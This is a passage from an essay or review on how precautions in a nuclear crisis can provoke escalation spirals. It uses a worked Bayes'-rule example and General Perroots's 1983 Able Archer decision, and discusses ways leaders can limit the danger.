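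The enemy's reaction can then seem to confirm the original warning. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5% chance of attack and disperses some bombers, and the enemy puts its own forces on alert. An enemy planning an attack would go on alert 90% of the time. An enemy with no such plan would normally go on alert 10% of the time, but 60% of the time after seeing the bombers move. By Bayes' rule, the leader's estimate should rise only to about 7%. A leader who forgets that the dispersal may have caused the alert will put the chance at about 32%, and may take a further step that frightens the enemy even more.

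NATO may have avoided such a spiral in November 1983, while practising the procedures for nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, learned that parts of the Soviet forces had gone on unusual alert and recommended against raising American readiness. Sankaran recounts that a presidential advisory board later called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". It was the right choice if the Soviet forces were reacting to the exercise, but it would have left American forces exposed if the Soviet forces had been preparing to attack. Perroots did not know how frightened Soviet leaders were, so the good outcome was partly due to luck.

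Leaders can reduce the danger by taking the least visible steps first and by checking whether the enemy's forces began to move before or after their own. They can also telephone the other government to explain a visible precaution, though a government planning an attack would offer the same explanation. Hidden precautions will not deter the enemy, however, and if the enemy discovers them, they may look more sinister than precautions announced openly.

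The objection is most serious for countries whose weapons are vulnerable. A country with submarines already at sea can begin with satellites and telephone calls. One that relies on mobile launchers may have to drive them out of their garrisons to save them, and it would do the same before firing them.
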